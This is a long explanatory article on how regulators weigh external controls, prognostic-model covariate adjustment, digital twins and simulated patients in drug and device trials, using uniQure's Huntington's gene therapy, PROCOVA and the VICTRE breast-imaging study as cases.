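Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that gradually takes away people's ability to move, think and live independently, and no approved drug slows it. uniQure has developed a gene therapy, AMT-130, which surgeons inject deep into the brain in a single operation. In its American study, uniQure (2026) randomised 26 patients: 10 to a high dose, six to a low dose and 10 to a sham operation without the drug. For the first 12 months, patients did not know which they had received. Four from the sham group then received the treatment. A European study treated another 13 people and had no control group.

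The randomised comparison therefore covered only the first year. For later years, uniQure drew controls from Enroll-HD, an observational study of people with Huntington's disease, and matched them to the treated patients by propensity score. In September 2025 it compared the 12 high-dose patients who had reached three years with 940 of these controls. The main measure was the cUHDRS, a composite score that falls as a patient gets worse. touchNEUROLOGY reported that the treated patients' scores had fallen by 0.38 points and the controls' by 1.52, a 75% slower decline (p = 0.003).

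Two months later the FDA told the company that it "no longer agrees" that this study could provide the main evidence for an application, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*. After a meeting in January 2026, the FDA strongly recommended a new randomised trial against sham surgery. When uniQure announced this in March, its shares fell more than 40% before the market opened, according to Fierce Biotech's *UniQure shares crash 40% as FDA rejects early approval path* (2026).

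A senior FDA official then gave reporters the agency's reasons on condition of anonymity. Pharmaceutical Executive's *uniQure and FDA Clash Over Regulatory Decision for Huntington’s Disease Therapy* (2026) reports two main objections. The first is that people in Enroll-HD never believed they had received a treatment, so they could not have had a placebo effect, which matters because parts of the Huntington's scales are subjective. The second is that at 12 months, the treated patients did better than the external controls but no better than the sham group. The official asked why a benefit would appear in one comparison and not the other.

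Surgery and hope may have improved everyone's scores for a while. In that case, the sham patients would also have outperformed the Enroll-HD patients, and the drug would have added nothing. Alternatively, the drug may work slowly, and the sham comparison may have been too small to detect its effect. HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure* (2026), from a news site that scientists write for affected families, notes that the researchers had designed that part of the study to test safety. The one-year data can't show which explanation is right, and better matching wouldn't help because nobody in Enroll-HD had the operation.

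A sham trial would separate them, but uniQure's chief medical officer said it would require patients to spend up to 12 hours under anaesthetic and have a shallow hole made in the skull. Tirrell reported in *FDA goes on offense amid surge of criticism for recent drug decisions* that, according to the FDA official, the agency had asked only for "one to three nicks in the scalp" and less than 30 minutes of anaesthesia. Janet Woodcock, a retired senior FDA official, told Tirrell that the agency owed the volunteers a full review and a public discussion. She took no view on the data.

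The two sides also disagree about whether the FDA changed its mind. uniQure said the agency had agreed in writing in late 2024. The official said a search of the records had found no such promise, and that the FDA had wanted an internal control group from the start. uniQure itself described the agreement as saying that the external comparison "may serve as the primary basis" for an application. Companies and regulators can easily read that wording differently, as a commitment or as permission to try.

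In June 2026 the FDA changed its position again. It told uniQure at a new meeting that it would accept the three-year analysis as the main basis for an accelerated approval application. Accelerated approval lets a drug onto the market on early evidence while the company runs a confirmatory trial. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, linked the reversal to the departures of Commissioner Makary and of Vinay Prasad, who had led the FDA's biologics centre. uniQure applied to the FDA and the MHRA in September.

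Later that month uniQure (2026) published new results, which were not part of the application. The company used an updated Enroll-HD dataset with 1,337 matched controls for the high-dose group.

| Analysis | High-dose patients | Change in treated | Change in controls | Slowing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, September 2025 | 12 | −0.38 | −1.52 | 75% | 0.003 |
| Three years, September 2026 | 15 | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
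| Four years, September 2026 | 12 | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |

The four-year difference of 0.71 points is not statistically significant. Its p-value implies a margin of error of nearly a full point either way. Recruiting more controls would hardly reduce that margin, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 12 treated patients.

The controls were missing 53% of their data at four years. uniQure found that the people who stopped attending had been declining faster than those who stayed, so the remaining controls were healthier than the original group, which would make the drug look worse than it is. When the company repeated the four-year analysis with its earlier set of controls, the slowing rose to 54% and the p-value fell to 0.041. The explanation is plausible, but the company ran this analysis after seeing the disappointing one. It is also uncomfortable that choosing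 between two versions of the same database can move a result across the usual 0.05 threshold.

Comparing the two doses gives more encouraging evidence, since both groups had the operation. At four years, the high-dose patients had declined by 0.91 points and the low-dose patients by 1.94. A placebo effect would not obviously produce that gap, but chance or differences in the patients' condition at entry could, because there were 12 patients at each dose and some of them came from the European study rather than the randomised one. On a separate scale of everyday abilities, the high-dose group's decline was 61% slower than the controls' at four years (p = 0.008).

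The FDA accepted the application for review in November 2026 and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. It tentatively plans to consult outside advisers at a public meeting first. uniQure is also preparing a confirmatory trial of about 200 people, in which two-thirds will get the therapy and the rest standard care. The control group will be recruited alongside the treated patients, but participants will know whether they had surgery, so the objection about placebo effects will remain.

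### Are the FDA's decisions inconsistent?

Other companies have similar complaints. BioSpace quoted Linda Marbán, chief executive of Capricor Therapeutics, saying that the FDA's leaders encourage the use of outside data but the message "doesn't seem to be translating down well into the review staff". In July 2025 the agency had turned down Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, partly because of its external comparison. Marbán said the company had followed the FDA's guidance throughout. Biohaven had a one-year placebo-controlled study of its drug for spinocerebellar ataxia, a disease that destroys coordination, and added a three-year comparison with outside patients. The FDA rejected Biohaven's application in November 2025, citing possible bias, unmeasured differences and a lack of advance planning.

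The agency has been more flexible elsewhere. It told Rezolute that the company would not need a randomised trial for a drug to treat dangerously low blood sugar caused by tumours, and that a study of as few as 16 patients could be enough.

Harpreet Singh, a former director of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, told BioSpace that the agency can advise on an external control while a company is designing it, but can't determine whether it is acceptable until the review is complete. The anonymous official made the same point in March, saying that "we have to see the data when we get it." This is partly right, because nobody can know before the data arrive how many controls will drop out or how well the two groups will match.

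Differences between the drugs also explain some of the apparent inconsistency. In early 2026 the FDA rejected Regenxbio's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, in part because the external controls were not comparable with the trial's patients. Within weeks it approved Denali's drug for the same disease based on a trial without a control arm. Denali had measured a substance that builds up in the fluid around the brain, and the drug reduced it by 91%. A reduction that large is hard to attribute to hope or to a poor choice of comparison patients, although doctors still have to find out how much the reduction helps the children.

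That defence does not cover uniQure. The FDA had the same three-year results from the same 12 patients in March and in June, and the objections about placebo effects applied equally both times. The agency may have decided that a fatal disease without a treatment justified accepting more uncertainty, and so far it has only agreed to review the evidence. But a company has to choose between an external control and a randomised trial years before it finds out how its reviewers will weigh that uncertainty, and the reviewers' superiors may have changed by then.

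## Predicted outcomes for patients inside a randomised trial

A company can also use data on past patients while keeping its randomised control group. It trains a model on data from people who received a placebo or standard care in earlier studies, then uses the model to produce a digital twin of each new participant from the measurements at their first visit. In a blood-pressure trial, the twin might be a single predicted reading at six months. movetheneedle.news' *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026) points out that a digital twin need not be a three-dimensional virtual body or a model that wearable sensors keep updating.

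The trial then runs as usual, and staff examine everyone in both groups. The predictions enter only the final analysis, where they account for some of the differences between patients that have nothing to do with the drug.

### The regression behind PROCOVA

Unlearn, a San Francisco company that builds such models, calls its method prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. A covariate is a characteristic of the patients, such as age or severity, that statisticians include in an analysis alongside the treatment. PROCOVA adds the model's prediction as one more covariate. In its simplest form, the analysis is a linear regression:

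$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_A A_i + \beta_M M_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*Y*ᵢ is patient *i*'s fall in blood pressure, *A*ᵢ is 1 for the drug and 0 for the control group, and *M*ᵢ is the fall the model predicted without the drug. The coefficients come from the trial's own data. *β*_A is the drug's estimated effect, and *β*_M is how much the actual fall increases, on average, for each extra mmHg predicted. The last term is the unexplained variation.

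Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, worked out how much this helps. All of them worked at Unlearn. The gain depends on *ρ*, the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. If *ρ* and the standard deviation *σ* are the same in both groups, the variance of the estimated effect is about

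$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_A) \approx (1-\rho^2)\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_0}\right)$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of treated and control patients.

Suppose a trial has 200 patients in each group and *σ* is 12 mmHg. Without the predictions, the standard error of the drug's effect is 1.20 mmHg. If *ρ* is 0.5, the predictions explain a quarter of the variance and the standard error falls to 1.04. The company could then recruit 300 patients instead of 400 and still have a standard error of 1.20. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of patients needed by only 9%, and halving it would take a correlation of about 0.7.

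The company could instead keep all 200 treated patients and reduce only the control group, to 120. It could then truthfully report 40% fewer control patients in a press release, although the whole trial would be only 20% smaller.

### Why a bad model does not bias the result

In this regression, the estimated effect works out as

$$\hat\beta_A = (\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0) - \hat\beta_M(\bar M_1 - \bar M_0)$$

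The bars denote averages for the treated group (1) and the control group (0). The first bracket is the ordinary comparison of outcomes. The second corrects for any chance difference in how well the groups were likely to do. Because the predictions appear only as a difference between the groups, an error that affects both groups equally cancels out.

The earlier blood-pressure model predicted a fall of 3 mmHg without the drug, when the true figure was 8. The drug's real benefit was 2 mmHg. Suppose the company uses this model in a randomised trial of 400 people. Blood pressure falls by 9.7 mmHg in the treated group and 8.3 in the control group, a difference of 1.4. The model had predicted falls without the drug of 2.7 in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group, so by chance the treated patients were expected to improve slightly less. If *β*_M is 1, the regression adds this 0.6 difference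 back and estimates a benefit of 2.0 mmHg. The model's error of 5 mmHg was the same in both groups, so it did not affect the estimate.

Other kinds of prediction error also do little harm. If the predictions are random noise, *β*_M is close to zero and the analysis is almost the same as one without them. If the predictions are negatively correlated with the outcomes, *β*_M is negative and the predictions are still useful. *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026) restates the general result that, in a randomised trial, the estimate approaches the true average effect as the trial grows, even if both the prediction and the regression are wrong.

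Schuler and colleagues also checked this with simulated trials of 500 people, repeating each scenario 10,000 times. Adding the predictions never increased the average error, but it hardly helped when the past patients differed from those in the trial, or when the ordinary covariates already captured all the information in the predictions.

This protection depends on random assignment and on the model using only information from before assignment. If the company updated the predictions with readings taken a month into treatment, the predictions would include part of the drug's effect, and the regression would subtract that part from the estimated effect.

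### The same predictions in place of control patients

If the company recruited only the 200 treated patients and compared their actual outcomes with their predicted ones, it would again claim a benefit of 7.0 mmHg (9.7 minus 2.7).

| Analysis | Estimated benefit (mmHg) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 treated and 200 control patients, no predictions | 1.4 | −1.0 to 3.8 |
| The same 400 patients, with predictions as a covariate | 2.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
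| 200 treated patients, with predictions instead of controls | 7.0 | 5.6 to 8.4 |

The last analysis has the narrowest interval, which is also the only one that excludes the true benefit of 2. This analysis has no control group to cancel the model's 5 mmHg error.

As movetheneedle.news notes, forecasts based on outcomes from earlier studies will make a new medicine look better than it is if standard care has improved since then. In a randomised trial, the control patients receive the improved care too.

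Researchers can also use a real control group to correct the predictions directly. Poulet, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials*, predict how each treated patient would have fared without treatment, but keep the randomised controls. In the example, the controls' blood pressure fell by 5.0 mmHg more than the model predicted. Adding 5.0 to the treated group's predicted fall of 2.7 gives an expected fall of 7.7 without treatment. Their actual fall was 9.7, so the benefit is again 2.0.

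### What the EMA and FDA accept

In September 2022 the EMA's human medicines committee accepted PROCOVA for the main analysis of phase 2 and 3 trials. Its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) covers randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure. The committee agreed that a poor model would not bias the estimate or produce extra false positives if the trial is large enough.

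The committee attached several conditions. The company must build the model from data independent of the trial and fix the score in advance. It should show that the score is likely to do better than ordinary covariates. The trial also needs enough patients to reveal side effects, even if fewer would be enough to show a benefit. Unlearn's demonstration had left out patients who dropped out, and the committee said this would be unacceptable in a regulatory analysis.

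The committee was also concerned that companies would expect too much of their models and recruit too few people. Unlearn proposed multiplying the expected correlation by a safety factor. The factor would be close to 1 after extensive testing on outside data, but perhaps 0.5 if the developers built and tested the model on the same data. With an expected correlation of 0.5, a factor of 0.9 would reduce a 400-patient trial to about 319 patients, while a factor of 0.5 would reduce it only to 375. The committee welcomed these rules of thumb but wanted companies to test other assumptions too.

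It declined to approve any general procedure for building the model, because it could not foresee whether prediction would work in every disease. It also noted that an ordinary regression may perform better than a score fixed in advance if the trial's patients differ from past patients, because the regression fits the weight of each covariate to the trial's own data.

The restriction to continuous outcomes has a mathematical reason. Suppose a drug raises the response rate from 20% to 50% in severe patients and from 50% to 80% in mild ones. The odds of a response quadruple in each group. But in a trial with equal numbers of both, the overall rate rises from 35% to 65%, and the odds become only about 3.4 times as high. Both figures are correct, but adjusting for severity makes the analysis estimate the first instead of the second.

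*Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) extends the method to such yes-or-no outcomes. Survival times pose a similar problem. According to *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026), adjustment is no longer guaranteed to be risk-free when the score is simply added to a Cox model, the usual regression for survival data.

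The FDA's 2023 guidance on covariate adjustment recommends that companies choose covariates in advance and adjust for them to gain precision. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* interprets this as allowing a model's score as a covariate, if the company locks the model and specifies the score before unblinding, when the analysts learn who received which treatment. A company could also argue for a low model risk rating under M15, since the trial still compares treated patients with real controls.

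### How many patients the method could save

Schuler and colleagues cite "folk wisdom" among statisticians that a good model explains 10% to 30% of the variance in outcomes, which would reduce the number of patients a trial needs by the same percentage. They tested their method on a finished trial in which 402 people with Alzheimer's disease received either a placebo or DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid. They trained a model on data from 6,919 past patients to predict decline on a cognitive test over 18 months. In the historical data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, which implies a 19% smaller trial.

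However, one ordinary score from the patients' first visit already had a correlation of 0.39. If a trial needed 400 patients without adjustment, adjusting for that score alone would reduce the number to about 340. Using the machine-learning model would reduce it to about 323, or about 17 fewer than the conventional analysis. In the new analysis, DHA showed no significant benefit by any of the methods.

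More recently, *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients* reanalysed a 45-person trial in a form of spinocerebellar ataxia. In the best case, predictions used with the prediction-powered method would have reduced the sample by 14.5%, or about six people. That reduction may be worthwhile in a rare disease, but the trial would still have needed a control group.

Unlearn's staff have helped write other recent studies. Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, applied PROCOVA to a finished trial of 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups*, used a synthetic dataset to simulate a trial of the Alzheimer's drug donanemab.

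Reanalyses and simulations estimate how many fewer patients a company could have recruited, but they don't test whether it would have correctly guessed the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes beforehand. If a company expects a correlation of 0.5 and so recruits 300 people instead of 400, but the correlation turns out to be 0.3, its chance of detecting the benefit falls from the planned 90% to about 84%.

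### Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft: one label for both uses

In October 2026 the German drug company Boehringer Ingelheim (2026) announced a partnership with Microsoft to develop "Digital Patient Twins". *Boehringer & Microsoft* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the companies will study models of disease progression, patient outcome predictions and trial simulations, beginning with lung health. They will also explore whether twins can support "synthetic and hybrid control arms", which Robinson describes as comparison groups that use existing patient data, either alone or combined with a conventional control group. The work is at the feasibility stage.

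Predicting patients' outcomes may allow a trial to use a smaller control group, but very different designs can achieve this. In the blood-pressure example, using the predictions as a covariate would reduce the control group from 200 people to 120, and the model's 5 mmHg error would not affect the result. A hybrid design that averaged 100 observed controls with 100 predicted ones would leave about half of that error in the estimate, and a design with no observed controls would leave all of it.

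Boehringer's chief medical officer, Lykke Hinsch Gylvin, says in McKinsey's *Lykke Hinsch Gylvin on the cutting edge of clinical trial design* that several of the company's studies already use digital twins to minimise the number of patients on placebo. It is unclear from her description which design these studies use.

Researchers mix the meanings too. *Causal inference and digital twins* discusses virtual control arms that partly replace real patients, and cites the EMA's opinion on PROCOVA as a sign of regulatory progress. But the EMA accepted predictions only as a covariate in a randomised trial, so its opinion does not support replacing control patients with them. *A digital twin technique using external observational data to reduce sample sizes* (Andrews and Collins, 2025) takes each participant's "twin" from an outside observational study, which is closer to an external control arm.

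A regulator therefore cannot tell from Boehringer and Microsoft's announcement how much proof their models will need. The regulator would need to know how many control patients each trial will recruit and whether the analysis will count any prediction as a control patient's outcome.

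## Simulated patients and virtual trials

A simulated patient, unlike a digital twin, may not be based on a real person. If a physiological simulation produced the 149 in row 37, nobody can check it against clinic notes or call the woman back for another reading. The company instead has to defend the simulation's equations and the settings that made her a 61-year-old with high blood pressure.

Much of the work on how to judge in silico trials concerns medical devices. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) says these trials could be a cheaper, faster and ethically preferable way to evaluate devices, but calls the credibility of their results a significant challenge. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (Aycock, Battisti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a virtual trial could help a company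 choose participants who are likely to respond, add virtual patients so that the company recruits fewer people, or replace human participants entirely. Scientists from the FDA's device centre contributed to both papers, but neither is official guidance.

### Six models in one trial

Suppose a company has designed a replacement heart valve that doctors thread through an artery on a thin tube and open inside the old valve. If it fits badly, blood leaks around the edge, and the patient may be hospitalized with heart failure. To simulate a trial of this valve, the company needs several models that pass results to one another. Aycock and colleagues distinguish six such models.

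| Model | What it does in the valve trial | How the company could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Calculates how the metal frame bends and springs open | Squeeze real frames in a laboratory and measure the force |
| Patient | Represents the shape and stiffness of the heart and artery | Compare it with donated tissue, animals and living patients |
| Device and patient together | Calculates how the frame presses on the artery and where gaps remain | Open real valves in physical copies of patients' arteries |
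| Virtual cohort | Supplies the range of shapes, sizes and stiffnesses | Compare the simulated population with a real one |
| Clinician | Chooses the valve size and position | Predict the position in real patients, then check their scans |
| Clinical outcome | Converts the size of the gap into a risk of hospital admission | Follow up patients whose data did not help build the model |

A company can build the virtual cohort from scans of real people, generate it from population statistics, or combine the two, for instance by giving scanned hearts a typical range of tissue stiffness. Generated patients must have realistic combinations of characteristics as well as realistic averages. Suppose 20% of real patients have a wide artery, 20% have a stiff one and 15% have both. The valve leaks badly in half of the patients with both and in 2% of everyone else, so 9.2% of real patients have a bad leak.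 If the company draws width and stiffness independently, only 4% of its virtual patients have both, and its trial predicts bad leaks in 3.9%. The cohort would still pass separate checks of width and stiffness.

The clinician model is easy to overlook. Some of a device's instructions are usually hard to put into numbers, and two competent doctors may choose different sizes for the same patient. The company can write rules that imitate these choices, ask real doctors to plan each virtual operation, or vary the device's position at random within a realistic range.

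Aycock and colleagues think the outcome model may be one of the hardest parts. Physics can predict the gap around the valve on the day of the operation, but a human trial counts hospital admissions and deaths over months or years, during which the body adapts. Doctors sometimes already know how the two are related, but more often they have only a hypothesis. In that case, the company needs one set of patients to work out the relationship and another to test it.

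### Testing the parts before the whole

Aycock and colleagues recommend gathering evidence for each of these models separately before testing the complete trial. Engineers do the same with other complicated systems, because errors in the parts can cancel out and still give a correct final answer. In the valve trial, the simulated arteries might be too soft, making leaks too rare, while the clinician model might choose valves that are too small, making leaks too common. The predicted leak rate could then match the current valve's exactly but be badly wrong for the next design.

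All six models need basic software verification, and the physics models need more. Engineers run the program on a problem with a known exact answer to check that it solves the equations correctly. They also have to choose how finely to divide the valve and artery, because the computer calculates the forces piece by piece. If halving the size of the pieces changes the predicted gap, the original pieces were too large.

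Validation starts in the laboratory, where engineers can control the conditions and measure forces directly. A model that fails there is unlikely to succeed in a beating heart, but passing is not enough, since a plastic artery does not move or heal like a living one. Models of the valve and the artery that work separately may also fail when combined. The company therefore also needs measurements from animals or patients.

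Uncertainty quantification estimates how much a simulation's result could change because its inputs are imprecise. Suppose 10,000 virtual patients produce a leak rate of 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.4% to 9.6%. But the company knows the stiffness of the tissue only roughly, and when it repeats the trial with the lowest and highest plausible values, the leak rate is 6% and 14%. If the regulator will accept no more than 10%, the company still can't tell whether the device meets the limit, and simulating a million patients would not help. Repeating the calculation for every virtual patient can take enormous computing power, so Pathmanathan and colleagues discuss shortcuts such as concentrating on the patients in whom the device is most likely to fail.

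The last step is to compare the complete virtual trial with a human study whose data the company did not use to adjust any of the models. Aycock and colleagues think that, depending on the model risk, a company may be able to skip rigorous testing at this stage if it has strong evidence for every part. That is a considerable concession, because testing the parts cannot reveal something missing from all of them.

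A simulation of a new device is hard to validate because the best evidence comes from patients who already have the device. Aycock and colleagues suggest collecting the necessary measurements during the animal studies and small human studies that makers of riskier devices normally carry out. The virtual trial could then reduce the size of the final human trial. A company that hoped to avoid human studies altogether would have little evidence to validate its outcome model.

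### VICTRE: a breast-imaging trial without patients

FDA scientists tested the idea by simulating a real trial on a computer. Ordinary digital mammography produces a flat x-ray image of the breast, in which overlapping tissue can hide a tumour. In digital breast tomosynthesis, the x-ray tube moves in an arc to take images from many angles, and a computer combines them into slices. Siemens had run a human trial to support its application to replace mammography with tomosynthesis on one of its machines. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated equivalent of that trial, VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation).

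The human trial ran from 2012 to 2016 and included 326 women without symptoms from seven clinics. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 104 of them. Each woman had both kinds of x-ray and therefore two doses of radiation. Thirty-one radiologists read the images.

The FDA team's program made each virtual patient by filling a breast-shaped volume with randomly generated fat, glandular tissue, milk ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, in cubes 0.05 mm wide. It used no patient scans. A second program, which simulates how soft materials deform, flattened the breast to between 3.5 and 6 cm thick, as a mammography machine does. The team generated 3,000 patients in four categories of breast density, in proportions that resembled those in the human trial. It excluded 14 because of computing errors, which left 2,986.

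The program then inserted lesions into 1,944 of these patients, at places where breast cancer often starts. Some were spiky-edged masses with a nominal diameter of 5 mm. Others were clusters of five tiny calcium deposits, each less than 0.2 mm across, which can be an early sign of cancer. One breast could contain up to eight lesions. The team cut the images into smaller regions and counted each as a case, which produced 31,055 mammography cases and 27,960 tomosynthesis cases.

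For the images, the team simulated the paths of individual x-rays from the tube through the breast to the detector, using published specifications of the Siemens machine. The team also simulated the readers, using 30 programs. Each program learned from 100 pairs of images which patterns of light and dark distinguish a region with a lesion from one without, then scored new cases. Unlike a radiologist, who has to search the whole image, the programs were given the shape to look for and its location in advance, according to *In silico imaging clinical trials*.

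Both trials measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen case with a lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

| Lesions | Trial | Mammography AUC | Tomosynthesis AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Virtual | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 |
| All | Human | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
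| Masses | Virtual | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 |
| Masses | Human | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Calcium deposits | Virtual | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 |
| Calcium deposits | Human | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |

The two trials agree well on the main result. Tomosynthesis was better in both, and the virtual trial's difference of 0.059 lies within the human trial's 95% confidence interval of about 0.010 to 0.076. The virtual trial's difference for masses also lies within the human interval. Badano and colleagues concluded that the FDA's assessment of this machine would have been similar if it had relied on the simulation.

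Calcium deposits were easier to find with tomosynthesis in the virtual trial but harder to find with it in the human one. The human trial had only 29 such lesions, and its 95% interval, from about −0.110 to 0.016, includes zero but not the virtual trial's figure of 0.027. Badano and colleagues still called the results consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcium deposits in both trials. That is a much weaker kind of agreement, and a regulator who had only the simulation would have believed that tomosynthesis was better for both types of lesion.

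A plausible explanation given in the paper is that real women move slightly during an x-ray, which blurs tiny specks, whereas the virtual patients did not move. The two trials also defined calcium deposits differently, and the human trial used two views of each breast while the virtual trial used one. If movement is the explanation, testing the models of the breast and the x-ray machine separately might never have exposed the problem, because neither included movement.

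How far VICTRE counts as a prediction also depends on what the team adjusted beforehand. During development, it changed the lesions until the mammography results were similar to published ones, though it fitted nothing in the x-ray physics to force agreement. Changing the lesions also affects the measured benefit of tomosynthesis, which depends on how hard they are to see. For masses, tomosynthesis raised the AUC by 0.124 in extremely dense breasts but by only 0.024 in fatty ones, where mammography's AUC was already 0.972. The team did not look at the tomosynthesis results until the models were final, so the difference between the two methods was a fairer test than either score alone.

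VICTRE used only one mass design and one calcium cluster design. It left out two other types of abnormality, which made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial. It tested whether readers could detect a lesion, not whether they could tell that it was cancer. It is also a single comparison with a trial that had already finished. Badano and colleagues warn that the result does not automatically apply to other machines.

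However, VICTRE took 1.75 years instead of about four, and the team estimated that it needed a third of the resources. The calculations took about two weeks, and nobody was exposed to radiation. The team also published all its code, settings and data, so a sceptic can regenerate the same patients, add movement and see what happens to the calcium deposits.

Simulated mammograms also have less demanding uses. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes M-SYNTH, a collection of them for training or comparing AI programs that detect breast lesions. It has images at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the recommended radiation dose, and records the exact position and outline of every mass. A clinic could not ethically produce such a set from real patients, because it would have to x-ray each woman five times.

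### When a generative model draws the anatomy

The FDA issued its main guidance on simulation for devices in November 2023. It covers models built from known laws of physics or physiology, such as VICTRE's x-ray physics, but not standalone machine learning. It sorts the evidence for a model into eight categories, including laboratory tests, comparisons with individual patients and comparisons with whole populations.

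The company adsilico combines the two kinds of model. A generative model creates the anatomy, and a physics simulation predicts what happens to an implant inside it. If the maker of the heart valve did this, the 2023 guidance would cover how to test the simulation of the metal frame and its contact with the artery, but would offer much less on how to test the model that generated the artery. The FDA's 2025 draft on AI covers training data and independent test data, but it concerns drugs. Neither document therefore fully covers a generative model used in a virtual trial of a device.

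A simulation calculates the forces on a valve just as precisely in an impossible heart as in a real one, so the physics cannot make up for an unrealistic anatomy. Aycock and colleagues mention generative AI as a source of virtual anatomies, and say the company should show that the patients are "similar, in a precisely defined way, to real patients". But their paper does not cover the credibility of data-driven models, so the company still has to decide which features to compare and how closely they must match.

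Research on synthetic mammograms shows why that choice matters. Developers often judge generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and synthetic pictures. A low score means the two sets are similar. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) examined two sets of synthetic mammograms whose FID scores were in the usual range for such images. The distribution of breast areas did not exactly match that of the real patients in either set, and one set included breasts larger than any in its training data.

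Some women have larger breasts than any woman in the training data, so these images might be realistic, but the developer cannot tell without x-rays of such women. A valve company would have the same problem with unusually wide arteries, and it would most like to simulate patients with rare anatomy because they are hard to recruit. The 10,000 hearts generated by a model trained on 500 people's scans still reflect the anatomy of those 500 people.

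Developers do not test synthetic images consistently either. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies that used them to develop medical AI. People assessed the images in only 50 of the studies, and the reviewers judged only 60 to have a low risk of bias overall. Programs trained to outline organs or tumours on synthetic images alone generally did worse than those trained on real ones, with a median drop of 10.2% in the standard measure of overlap. Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped a little.

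### A topological test for synthetic mammograms

A more demanding test appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026. Statisticians from Virginia Tech and three other universities developed it to determine whether synthetic images could replace patients' images in a trial, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). The FDA's device centre helped fund the work. The method combines statistics with computational topology, the study of how the parts of a shape connect.

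Topological methods commonly apply a series of brightness thresholds to an image. In a mammogram with a cluster of five calcium deposits, only the deposits are visible at a very high threshold, as five separate pieces. As the threshold falls, the tissue around them appears and the pieces merge. The computer records the brightness at which each piece appears and the brightness at which it joins another. Real deposits stay separate over a wide range of thresholds, while specks of random noise merge almost at once. If a generative model smeared the five deposits into one, this record would change even if the average brightness stayed the same.

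Statisticians can then compare the records from many synthetic and real images and calculate whether chance could explain the difference. The PNAS paper tested its method on synthetic mammograms and real patient data at different radiation doses. Varying the dose is useful because a lower dose makes a mammogram grainier, and a good synthetic image should deteriorate in the same way.

Yulia Gel, one of the statisticians, said the aim was for trials with synthetic data to "reach the same conclusions we would get with real ...". Similar images are not quite enough. If the synthetic lesions were slightly too easy to see, both x-ray methods would score close to 1 and the difference between them would shrink, as it did in VICTRE's fatty breasts. A test on whole images might miss such a small discrepancy, especially with few images to compare, so a company would still need to show that readers perform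 similarly on real and synthetic cases. Gel's team is discussing with the FDA how to adapt the method for reviewing devices before and after they reach the market.

### Computer models as nonclinical evidence for drugs

For drugs, the FDA's latest changes concern evidence gathered outside human trials. In March 2026 it published a draft on alternatives to animal tests, and in September a rule listed computer models among the nonclinical methods for drugs. Such a model might predict whether a drug will disturb the heart's rhythm. Nonclinical evidence helps a company and the FDA decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to people. The rule does not make simulated patients count as trial participants, and a company that wanted to use them to show that a drug works would still need to justify the model under M15.

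China encouraged the use of virtual patients in June 2026. Swissinfo reported in May that drug companies were more cautious about simulating how groups of virtual patients would respond to a drug than about using AI to plan a trial's sites and timetable, because the simulations could directly influence regulatory decisions.

### AI forecasts of drug trials

A company can also use a virtual trial privately, to decide whether a human trial is worth running. In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent drug trials before the results were known. By October it had been right about five of six, as Beasley reported in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (2026). The company says it uses DNA sequencing to simulate people who meet a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on them.

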